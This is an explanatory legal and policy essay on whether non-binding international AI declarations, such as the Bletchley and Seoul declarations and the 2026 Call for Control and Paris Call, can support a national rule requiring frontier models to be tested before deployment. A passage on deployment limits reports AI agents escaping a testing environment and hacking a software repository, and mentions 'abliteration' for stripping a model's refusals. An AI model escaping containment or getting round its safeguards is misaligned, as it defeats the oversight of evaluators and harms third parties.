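# Non-binding international agreements on AI and domestic limits on deployment

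## What it means for a non-binding agreement to set a domestic limit

Since 2023, governments have issued several international declarations on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models yet built. Countries at a British summit adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The next summit, in South Korea, produced a second text, which the Australian Government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission put their names to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland released. These are non-binding instruments, which states adopt without intending to create legal obligations under international law. Lawyers call such texts soft law when they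 still influence how people make, read or apply law.

A government that signs a non-binding declaration may want to turn it into a domestic rule. Another government, or the same one after an election, may want no rule. How much the declaration can help the first government or hinder the second depends partly on politics and partly on law, and the legal question is much older than AI.

This section's running example is a "testing rule", under which a signatory state bars a frontier model from its market until a qualified independent evaluator has tested it. The rule draws on the first point of the Call, in which the leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. But it goes much further than that point, which the leaders addressed to companies. They did not ask governments to keep untested models off the market, and the statement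 sets up no mandatory testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. A minister who proposes the testing rule can therefore say that it pursues an aim the signatories share, but not that they agreed on the rule.

### Treaties and non-binding instruments

A treaty differs from a political declaration in whether the participants intended to take on legal obligations, though heads of government can negotiate both with equal care and sign both with the same publicity. The United Nations secretariat, which registers treaties, applies this test in its *Treaty Handbook*. A treaty must impose obligations under international law "as opposed to mere political commitments", and that intention must be clear on the face of the text. Mathias Forteau quotes the passage in his *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*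 (2025) for the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law.

The Commission is now drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. Its drafting committee has provisionally defined them as written agreements between states, international organisations or both that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*). Fife, the committee's chair, presented the definition in June 2026 and reported that the project deals with documents containing commitments, not political agreements of every kind. On that reading, the September Call may be weaker than the agreements the Commission has in mind, because its signatories mostly ask others to act and promise little themselves.

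Since nobody can look inside a government's head, lawyers read intention mainly from wording. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, a set of slides by a British treaty lawyer, pairs the vocabulary of treaties with its non-binding substitutes. A selection:

| Treaty | Non-binding instrument |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | accept, approve, decide |
| parties | participants |
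| obligations | commitments |
| enter into force | come into effect |

States use the code differently. British drafters treat "will" as safe for non-binding texts. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that for the United States "will" does not settle whether a text is binding, and advises negotiators to write "should" or "intend to". Titles are even less reliable. The State Department notes that the United States has signed memorandums of understanding that it considers binding, and Fife cited *Somalia v. Kenya*, in which the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum of understanding was a treaty. A government also cannot easily escape clear language by later claiming that it meant something less binding. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, which Forteau discusses, the Court held that such an intention could not prevail over the instrument's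 terms.

Drafters who want to be certain that an agreement is non-binding add a disclaimer. One of Hill's samples, from an arrangement between the United Kingdom and Rwanda, provides that the arrangement "will not be binding in International law". The Commission's drafting committee considers such a clause "normally sufficient" but does not call it conclusive, because the rest of a document can contradict it.

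By these standards, the AI declarations are clearly non-binding. Their typical wording is "we encourage" at Bletchley, "we call for" and "we advocate for" at Seoul, and "call for" again in September 2026. These phrases are weaker than "will", which at least expresses a political promise. The Call contains no disclaimer, but it also has no "shall", no ratification procedure and no dispute settlement clause, and leaders of other countries can join simply by endorsing it.

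Signing more of them does not change the result. In the South China Sea arbitration China argued that a run of bilateral statements reinforced one another until they became binding, and the tribunal rejected this: repeating aspirational political statements does not by itself produce a binding agreement. Forteau sets beside it an arbitration between two Canadian provinces that bears directly on the testing rule. The tribunal there held that acting consistently with a document is not enough to prove that it binds, since a government may have other reasons for acting that way. One would have to show that it acted because of an obligation in the text. So if Canada or Kenya adopted a testing rule next year, the September Call would remain as non-binding as before. (Customary international law, which grows out of general practice that states accept as law, is a separate route with stricter conditions.)

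### Two senses of "consensus"

People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to international consensus, often without noticing that they mean different things by it. In diplomacy, a conference adopts a text by consensus when no participant formally objects, so a single government can block consensus in any body where it has a seat. In ordinary speech, consensus means wide agreement, which a single government cannot prevent by staying away.

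The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the September Call at its launch. No conference put the text to them for adoption, so their absence was not a formal objection, and the signatories cannot present their silence as acceptance either. The Call can therefore show consensus only in the ordinary sense of wide agreement, and even that needs qualifying. Its twenty signatories are about a tenth of the UN's membership. They are a fairly diverse group that includes Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, but not the United States or China, whose companies build most frontier models. The record roughly supports a claim of wide agreement among states that would mainly be importing the technology.

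### How an international text reaches national law

In some countries, including the United Kingdom, even a treaty does not change what a company may sell until parliament acts. Lawyers call these systems dualist. Professor Gardiner told a UK Parliament committee that legislation is the main way the UK gives effect to treaties, and that one method is to copy the treaty's wording into an Act, as Parliament did for carriage by air.

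Other systems, called monist, apply at least some treaties directly. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone take effect on publication and override conflicting statutes. The United States falls between the two systems. Its president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators, as an older UK Parliament factsheet notes, and the constitution ranks them among the supreme law of the land. But American courts directly enforce only treaties they regard as "self-executing", and enforce the rest only after Congress implements them.

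Both routes start from a treaty, and a declaration is not one. The prime minister of the Netherlands signed the September Call, but a Dutch judge could not apply it to an AI developer as if it were a treaty provision. In Britain, a treaty has to go before Parliament for 21 days, during which members can oppose ratification. The UK Parliament guide to procedure treats non-binding instruments separately, as political rather than legal commitments. Much of their appeal to governments that want to act quickly is that senators don't have to vote on them, but they have no force of their own in national law.

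Non-binding agreements can acquire legal force in domestic law. Fife explained that his committee added the words "under international law" to its definition because a non-binding agreement can still produce binding effects under a participant's internal law. A legislature might copy the agreement's text into a statute, or pass one that gives the text legal force by referring to it (incorporation by reference). A court might also use the agreement to help interpret an existing law. In each case, a national institution supplies the legal force. The testing rule would bind companies because a parliament or an authorised regulator had adopted it, and a company that broke it would be breaking national law, not the Call.

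### Justifying a limit and constraining a government

A text with no legal force can still matter to a national rule, because states usually do not need international permission to regulate. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Lawyers still argue about how far that freedom extends to conduct abroad, but it is hardly controversial for sales at home. The restrictions that do apply to regulating those sales come from a country's own constitution and from treaties it has already joined, especially trade agreements.

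Recent American practice shows that a government can keep a frontier model from users without any international declaration. By late July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Export controls are an unusual tool for this, and Fortune described the policy as having few rules and little transparency, so it is not a good example of regulation. Even California, which is not a sovereign state, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026).

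A non-binding international agreement cannot authorise the testing rule, so a minister who says that the agreement "justifies" the rule may mean one of three other things. She may mean that it adds evidence, because 20 governments looked at the same incidents and judged the risk serious. This is weaker evidence than the incidents themselves, and legislators can fairly ask how much independent assessment each government did before signing. She may mean that the agreement makes the rule more legitimate by showing that it answers a shared concern and is not a whim or a favour to local industry. Or she may mean that the agreement would help defend the rule in law. If a court or trade panel asks whether a restriction pursues a genuine aim by reasonable means, it helps to show that other governments recommended something similar. It helps less the more the rule differs from what they recommended,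 and the testing rule already differs somewhat.

Some signatories have a further reason to want agreement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that the risks of AI cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). His argument implies that one country's limit will not be enough, but not that the country lacks the right to impose it.

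Constraining a government that does not want a limit is much harder. Australia's prime minister signed the Call, and on 10 November 2026 his government said it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies operating in the country. A later Australian government that opposed the plan could drop it without breaching the Call, and no other signatory would have a legal claim against it. If a government never signed, other countries cannot even accuse it of breaking a promise. The American president did not sign, and just before the Call appeared he had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

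A non-binding agreement can still create other kinds of pressure. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* acknowledges that such an instrument may carry significant moral or political weight. An opposition party can quote it, a judge may find it useful, and a company that has to pass a test to sell in one market may decide to run the same test everywhere. All of these depend on someone other than the reluctant government choosing to act. A declaration can thus be quite useful to a minister who already wants a limit but nearly useless against one who doesn't. Evidence that declarations have helped willing ministers is therefore only weak evidence that they can constrain a reluctant government.

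### Why deployment is easier to limit than development

Companies train frontier models in data centres that, for most signatories, are in another country. *Lotus* is again the usual starting point: a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. An Australian inspector, for example, cannot enter a Californian laboratory and order it to stop a training run. A state has more control over deployment within its own territory, because the company has paying customers there and often signs contracts with local firms. The regulator can prohibit that business and fine those involved.

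The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in regulation. One entry covers safety evidence before release, and another covers controls on training, containment and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation).

A state can use access to its market to influence what happens abroad. Australia's proposal would require companies that want to operate there to maintain security controls during both development and deployment, and to allow independent evaluation of their models, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). This is the closest real case to the testing rule, but it is still only an announcement, with no draft law, thresholds or starting date. A duty to allow evaluation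 is also milder than a ban on sale until an evaluation has been completed.

A harder complication for supporters of deployment limits is that these limits miss some dangers. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software. Those agents were running inside an evaluation, so a rule about what companies may offer the public would not have applied to them. The Call itself relies on cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards. These cases are decent evidence that a model may misbehave once customers have it, so they support testing before release. They also point to a danger that arises before release, where the importing state cannot reach it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, create another gap after release, because a ban on selling the model does not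 remove copies already in circulation.

### The tests a testing rule must pass

An official who drafts the rule, and the legislators, judges and critics who then examine it, will want answers to roughly these questions:

1. What did the signatories actually agree on, and does it support a ban on untested models or only the general aim of testing?
2. Does any of it bind a state, including one that refused to sign?
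3. Which national statute or regulation gives the rule its force, and did the body that adopted it have the power to do so?
4. Will the courts uphold the rule, and what weight will they give the declaration when they read the law around it?
5. Can the state lawfully apply the rule to a company based abroad, and is it compatible with the trade agreements the state has signed?
6. Can the rule have any effect inside a country that stayed out?
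7. Will the government keep the rule if an outside power, meaning a state with leading AI developers that did not join, threatens tariffs or other retaliation?
8. Is the rule worth having if the most important developers' home governments reject it, given that companies may withhold their models from the market altogether?

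## What the AI declarations say and who stayed outside them

An official who drafts the testing rule can cite many international texts. The oldest in regular use are the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. In October 2023 the G7 governments issued a code of conduct, named after that year's summit in Hiroshima, for companies that build advanced AI. AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India each produced a declaration, and two more texts, the Call for Control and the Paris Call, followed in autumn 2026. The last column of the table gives the commitment in each text that comes closest to a specific instruction.

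| Text and date | Endorsers | US | China | UK | EU | Most specific commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019 | 47 by 2024, including the EU | Yes | No, but joined a G20 version | Yes | Yes | Means to override, repair or retire systems that risk undue harm |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | 7 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Developers use internal and independent external testing |
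| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Support for an international research network on frontier AI safety |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Create or expand AI safety institutes |
| Seoul statement (ministers), May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe |
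| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 at release | No | Yes | No | Yes | An observatory of AI's energy use |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 states and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A voluntary shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | No | No | No | Commission president only | Companies test before deployment and admit independent evaluators |
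| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 confirmed states, plus companies and civil-society groups | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | Developers can shut down models within their control |

The declarations with the most endorsers contain the weakest commitments. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose endorsers promised little beyond sharing tools voluntarily. A declaration with few endorsers can also be imprecise, as the Paris Call shows.

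The Bletchley row is probably the most useful one for a legislator who wants the outside powers on her side, because the United States and China both signed. The signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported at the time that they had also agreed to introduce risk-based policies covering transparency and testing. They accepted nothing about timing or independent evaluators, and the American signature came from the Biden administration, whose successor takes a very different view of AI rules. Still, the legislator can point out that both powers have accepted the case for testing frontier models.

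China's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration is weak evidence of opposition, because the session was deliberately small. The Canadian Prime Minister's office lists the G7, Singapore, the UN and the OECD as attending, along with developers such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. China took part in the ministers' session the next day but did not sign their statement.

In the Seoul ministerial statement, ministers also aimed to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The French summit's statement contains no such thresholds. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This promise is the closest any from these summits comes to a deployment limit, but it lets each company decide where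 the limit lies.

### The Call for Control, clause by clause

The Call is fewer than 300 words long, excluding the signatures. Some reports, including *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), count 21 signatory countries, but the list published by Finland's president has 20. The higher figure probably counts Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, but only eight of the European Union's 27 member countries signed, so her signature does not show that all 27 governments agree.

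The testing rule relies on the leaders' first request, which is ambiguous in two ways. The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Mandatory" could mean required by a company's own protocol or by statute. "Pre-deployment" may apply only to "testing", so a developer could run its own tests before release, allow independent evaluation afterwards and still claim to have done what the leaders asked. The testing rule combines pre-deployment testing with independent evaluation. That is a reasonable reading of what the leaders wanted, but a company's lawyer could easily argue that the two are separate.

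The second request, to governments and regional organisations, covers common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access for every region to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A signatory that passed an incident-reporting law could fairly claim to be doing its part. The request for access also helps smaller states, because a country that requires an independent test needs someone able to carry it out. Kenya or Moldova could cite the Call when asking a better-equipped signatory to share its evaluators.

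The third request goes to all UN members, including those that never signed. The leaders ask them to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Exploring the idea commits nobody to creating the institution, and convening states falls well short of stopping a release. The larger gap is that the Call does not specify which capabilities would count, how to measure them, or who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The ministers at Seoul had left this question open more than two years earlier.

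A legislator therefore has to find a threshold elsewhere. Existing thresholds use computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's frontier AI law uses 10^26. Both are easy to administer because a developer knows roughly how much computation it used. But they measure the computation used to train a model and only indirectly what it can do, whereas the Call refers to capabilities. A bill that copied the EU's threshold and cited the Call as its authority would be conflating computation with capabilities.

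### What the Paris Call adds

President Emmanuel Macron convened the second autumn meeting on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. The resulting text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is longer and more detailed than the September text. Its signatories also differ in kind, as they include company chiefs and civil-society groups alongside governments. They name the Call for Control among the efforts they are building on, so France, which was absent in September, has at least acknowledged it.

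The wording is firmer in places. The signatories repeatedly "commit", and at one point they "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. "Agree" is a treaty term in the vocabulary list that British drafters use, but one such word hardly makes the document a treaty, since it calls itself a declaration and private companies signed it.

The passage on safety standards is the most useful to a regulator. The signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This wording clearly implies that national authorities may set standards for frontier models. The word "recognized" also allows an authority to adopt someone else's standard, which suits a small country without the staff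 to write its own.

The passage is circular for a drafter who consults the Paris Call to find out what the standard should be, because it refers her back to her own national authorities. It also doesn't specify which authorities are competent. An American developer could say that it answers to the authorities where it builds the model, while a Dutch regulator could say that it is competent for every model on sale in the Netherlands. The wording supports both readings, but the testing rule works only under the second.

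The commitment is weaker later in the text, in the duties that apply only to developers. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks its existing arrangements are adequate has promised nothing new. Developers' promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such qualifiers and would be easier to put into a statute.

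The next table goes through what a testing statute has to settle and what each text offers.

| Question for the drafter | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Frontier models, with no definition | Frontier models, with no definition |
| When must the test happen? | Before deployment, for testing at least | Over the model's lifecycle, with no fixed point |
| Who carries it out? | "Qualified" evaluators, with no criteria | Credible, competent and independent third parties, with no criteria |
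| What access do they get? | Enough to assess the risks | No answer |
| What do they look for? | No list | Dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction; autonomy, misalignment and loss of control |
| What counts as a pass? | No answer | Whatever national authorities set or recognise |
| What happens after a failure? | No answer | Developers must be able to shut a model down, but have no duty to withhold it |

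She could take the timing and the access clause from the Call and the list of risks from the Paris Call, and cite both honestly. She would have to supply her own definition of a frontier model, evaluator qualifications, pass mark and penalty. A developer is most likely to challenge those parts, and neither declaration offers much support for them.

Other parts of the Paris Call are closer to finished law. Policy makers commit to offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the text includes most of what a statute needs: it protects employees and other stakeholders from legal or professional retaliation when they report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, which a limit on deployment does not.

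The signatories promise less on incidents. They recognise the value of sharing information about serious ones and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". For open-weight models, they acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, but make no specific promise about it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text is too weak.

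The preamble may be the most useful part for supporters of regulation. In it, the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, list three areas of "consensus", the first of which is the need for a clear, understandable and predictable regulatory framework. This does not commit the companies to any particular framework, and companies also use the word "predictable" when they want fewer rules. But if one of these companies later told a parliament that frontier AI needed no regulation at all, a member could quote the sentence in reply.

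### Six states or nine

Sources differ on which governments signed in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office named six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026).

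*ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, helps explain the difference. It cites the Élysée for two lists, one of the eight countries whose leaders joined the meeting and one of the six that signed. The eight attending countries plus France, the host, are exactly the nine on the Dutch list. The most likely explanation is that someone in The Hague mistook the attendance list for the list of signatories. The Dutch page also leaves out Sakana AI, a company on the Canadian list, which suggests some haste.

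Late signatures could also explain the gap, since the text is open to new supporters and the Canadian office said the list would keep changing. But the Dutch ministry posted its page on the morning of 10 November, and Stanciuc was still reporting six that evening. Accounts of what the leaders said offer weak support for the same conclusion. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Finland's president confirmed that his country supported the declaration, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, spoke about technical cooperation and stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

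Six is the number to cite, and naming Britain or Japan as a signatory would first require confirmation from that country's government. The count affects how much the Paris Call adds, because five of the six governments, all but France, had already signed the Call for Control. If six is right, Macron's meeting added only France to the September group of governments, along with ten companies and four civil-society organisations. If nine is right, it added four governments, including France, Japan and Britain, which are important AI powers.

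Google and Meta did not sign. No official EU representative was on the list of participants, according to dpa-AFX. The EU's absence is odder than the companies', because the EU writes much of the relevant law for three of the six states.

### The reasons governments gave

Governments seldom explain why they have not signed a declaration. When they do, their reasons vary widely, and only some are objections to testing.

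The United States objects to regulation of AI. It gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, according to CNA's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. But Vice-President J.D. Vance had in effect given one when he warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, as Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reported. A year later in New Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which committed it to little because it sets no binding rules. President Trump has since said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same remarks he said that the technology had "some bad elements"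 and that "we have to watch it".

These are general positions, and neither Stanciuc nor dpa-AFX reports why the United States did not sign the Paris Call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The US record suggests that the government will discuss AI risk, and even endorse a declaration about it, as long as nobody asks it to regulate. The Call for Control was unlikely to meet that condition because its first request includes the word "mandatory".

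Britain's explanation in 2025 was nearly the opposite. CNA reported that a spokesperson first said the country would join only initiatives in its national interest. The government then added that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. Those objections are a poor basis for counting Britain among the opponents of testing. Its absence from the September Call is harder to explain. Stanciuc pointed out that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. He may have preferred to avoid endorsing a text that Washington disliked, but that is a guess.

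China has said the least. It signed at the large gatherings in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but stayed out of the smaller texts, and no reason was widely reported in any of these cases. It has openly objected to exclusive membership. When the United States announced a new agreement among its partners in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, as VOA (2026) reported.

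A critic of the testing rule may argue that three major powers have rejected what the signatories want. The evidence supports this fairly well for the United States, but it shows only that Britain and China did not sign.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The agreement Mao was asked about is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the US State Department announced on 15 November 2026. The other nine members are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All of them take part in Pax Silica, a US initiative from December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains.

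The declaration concerns security of supply. According to VOA, the members say they will work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and the declaration also covers infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, energy and computer networks. The State Department's text calls for joint action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices". VOA's account does not mention testing models or limiting what companies may offer the public.

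The San Francisco Declaration and the Call compete for members more than they contradict each other. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both within two months and evidently saw no conflict. Of the six large countries absent from the Call (the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India), four are in the San Francisco group. That group includes no EU members and none of the six confirmed Paris signatories. On this evidence, Washington can assemble a coalition on securing the AI industry, but the September signatories can assemble a somewhat larger one on controlling it.

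The San Francisco members say they want to protect private investment and ensure "a level playing field for innovation and growth", wording that could still cause trouble for a testing rule. If Australia barred untested models, an American official could quote it and argue that a ban on American products is unfair. The Australian minister could reasonably answer that every developer has to pass the same test, including Australian ones. Her answer would be much weaker if the threshold for testing covered only American companies, which might happen because there are few frontier developers anywhere else.

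### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two outside powers, have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI, and said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"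 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Two months later, the channel was still mostly a plan. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. VOA, relaying Reuters, reported that the notification mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

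Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

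According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, and the Americans have not explained what counts as human involvement. Centrum.cz asked in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm every strike. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor the arrangement, as Udinmwen (2026) also noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

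Shenzhen would not even count as a non-binding agreement under the Commission's provisional definition from the first section, which covers only written agreements. It also offers no rule about which AI systems may reach the public. A legislator could use Xi's phrase about human control, which closely resembles the September signatories' demand that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control. She can fairly say that Xi shares that aim in its most general form and that, by Bessent's account, Trump accepts a version of it for weapons. Neither president has publicly addressed how to get from that aim to a test before release.

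Before Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI systems. Neither side's account of the meeting mentions any progress on this. If Washington and Beijing agreed on common tests, a third country could require them too, and it would be hard to accuse that country of inventing obstacles. The two powers also continue to compete while they talk. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

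### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain will probably lead the next attempt at a text that includes everyone. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. At the Paris meeting Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and his office said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and work to advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The British government has not published a draft, and its plan ties safety closely to the benefits of AI, such as treatments for cancer and dementia.

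The G20 includes countries missing from the autumn declarations, among them the United States, China, India and Japan. It works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In 2019 it adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. All members, including the United States and China, could accept them, largely because they are very general. Burnham will find it hard to persuade an American president who has declared himself against globalist regulation to accept the word "mandatory".

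He might do better with a more modest sentence in which governments accept that each may set conditions for its own market. Takaichi's remark that states can oversee models in different ways and the Paris signatories' reference to standards set by national authorities both suggest such wording. The Trump administration might accept it, since it creates no global regulator. A sentence like that, signed by the United States and China, could help a minister defend the testing rule at home more than a stronger demand that neither had signed.

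## Whether agreement among some states can bind the rest

Supporters of the testing rule have one legal argument that could bind the United States without its signature. Governments have declared repeatedly since 2023 that developers should test frontier AI. Supporters can argue that enough repetition turns these declarations into customary international law, which binds even states that never signed anything. Some customary rules did grow out of texts that had no legal force when governments adopted them, but the conditions are strict and the AI declarations are far from meeting them.

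### Practice and acceptance as law

The most widely used account of those conditions is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The General Assembly's legal committee adopted its resolution on the topic without a vote, according to a United Nations report. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Lawyers have to prove each element separately. A habitual practice doesn't create a rule if states don't regard it as law, nor does a belief about the law that no practice supports, which the Commission calls "mere aspiration".

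A general practice must be widespread, representative and fairly consistent, but no fixed number of states has to follow it. It consists mainly of what governments do. The International Law Commission excludes the conduct of private actors, so the safety promises that companies made at Seoul and Paris do not directly count towards it. Among the signatories of the Call for Control, even Australia has so far only announced a law. China arguably has more relevant practice than most signatories, because since 2023 it has required security assessments for many generative AI services offered to its public. But those assessments largely concern political content, and the Commission asks for conduct that deals with the same or similar issues.

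Acceptance as law is even harder to show. States must follow the practice because they believe international law requires or entitles them to, not merely because it is politically convenient. If Canada passed a testing rule because its ministers feared cyberattacks, the rule would count as practice but would not show that belief. The Commission notes that national legislation is usually the product of political choice, but that it can be good evidence of acceptance as law where the legislature specifies that custom requires it. Signatories who wanted to build a customary rule could therefore include such a statement in their bills. Nothing in the Call suggests that they think custom requires such legislation.

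The Commission's twelfth conclusion deals with resolutions of international organisations and conferences. A resolution cannot create custom by itself, however often states repeat it. It can be evidence of what states accept as law, or it can encourage a practice that later becomes law. Its weight depends on its wording and on who supported it, and texts from bodies with limited membership generally count for less than those of the General Assembly. The Call is weak evidence by these standards because no conference adopted it and its twenty signatories ask for testing without mentioning any existing legal duty to test.

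Silence can also count as acceptance, but only if a government knew of a practice and the circumstances called for a reaction. If several countries adopted testing rules and the United States never protested, its silence would be some evidence that it considered such rules lawful, but would not show that it thought itself obliged to adopt one. Repeated practice could therefore help a minister who wants a limit well before it could oblige an unwilling government to adopt one.

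### Three cases at the International Court

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) show how hard it is to turn an agreement among some states into law for others. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, with every point on the boundary equally far from the nearest coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards, so this method would have given it a small share. A 1958 treaty contained the equidistance rule, but Germany had signed the treaty without ratifying it. Its neighbours argued that the rule had become customary law and bound Germany anyway.

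The Court rejected the claim by Denmark and the Netherlands by 11 votes to 6, as Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* records. It required state practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", including among states whose interests the rule specially affected. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but the Court saw no proof that the states involved had felt legally obliged to use it. The Court did accept that custom can form quickly, which helps supporters of AI rules. The rest of the comparison hurts them, because equidistance was a precise method in a binding treaty, while a request to "explore creating" an institution is neither precise nor binding.

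*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) is the better precedent for them. Nicaragua complained that the United States had armed rebels against its government and mined its harbours. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter, so the judges had to decide whether customary international law separately prohibited the use of force. They relied partly on a 1970 General Assembly declaration, reasoning that a state's consent to such a text could show that the state accepted its rules. The Court ruled against the United States, which had supported the declaration.

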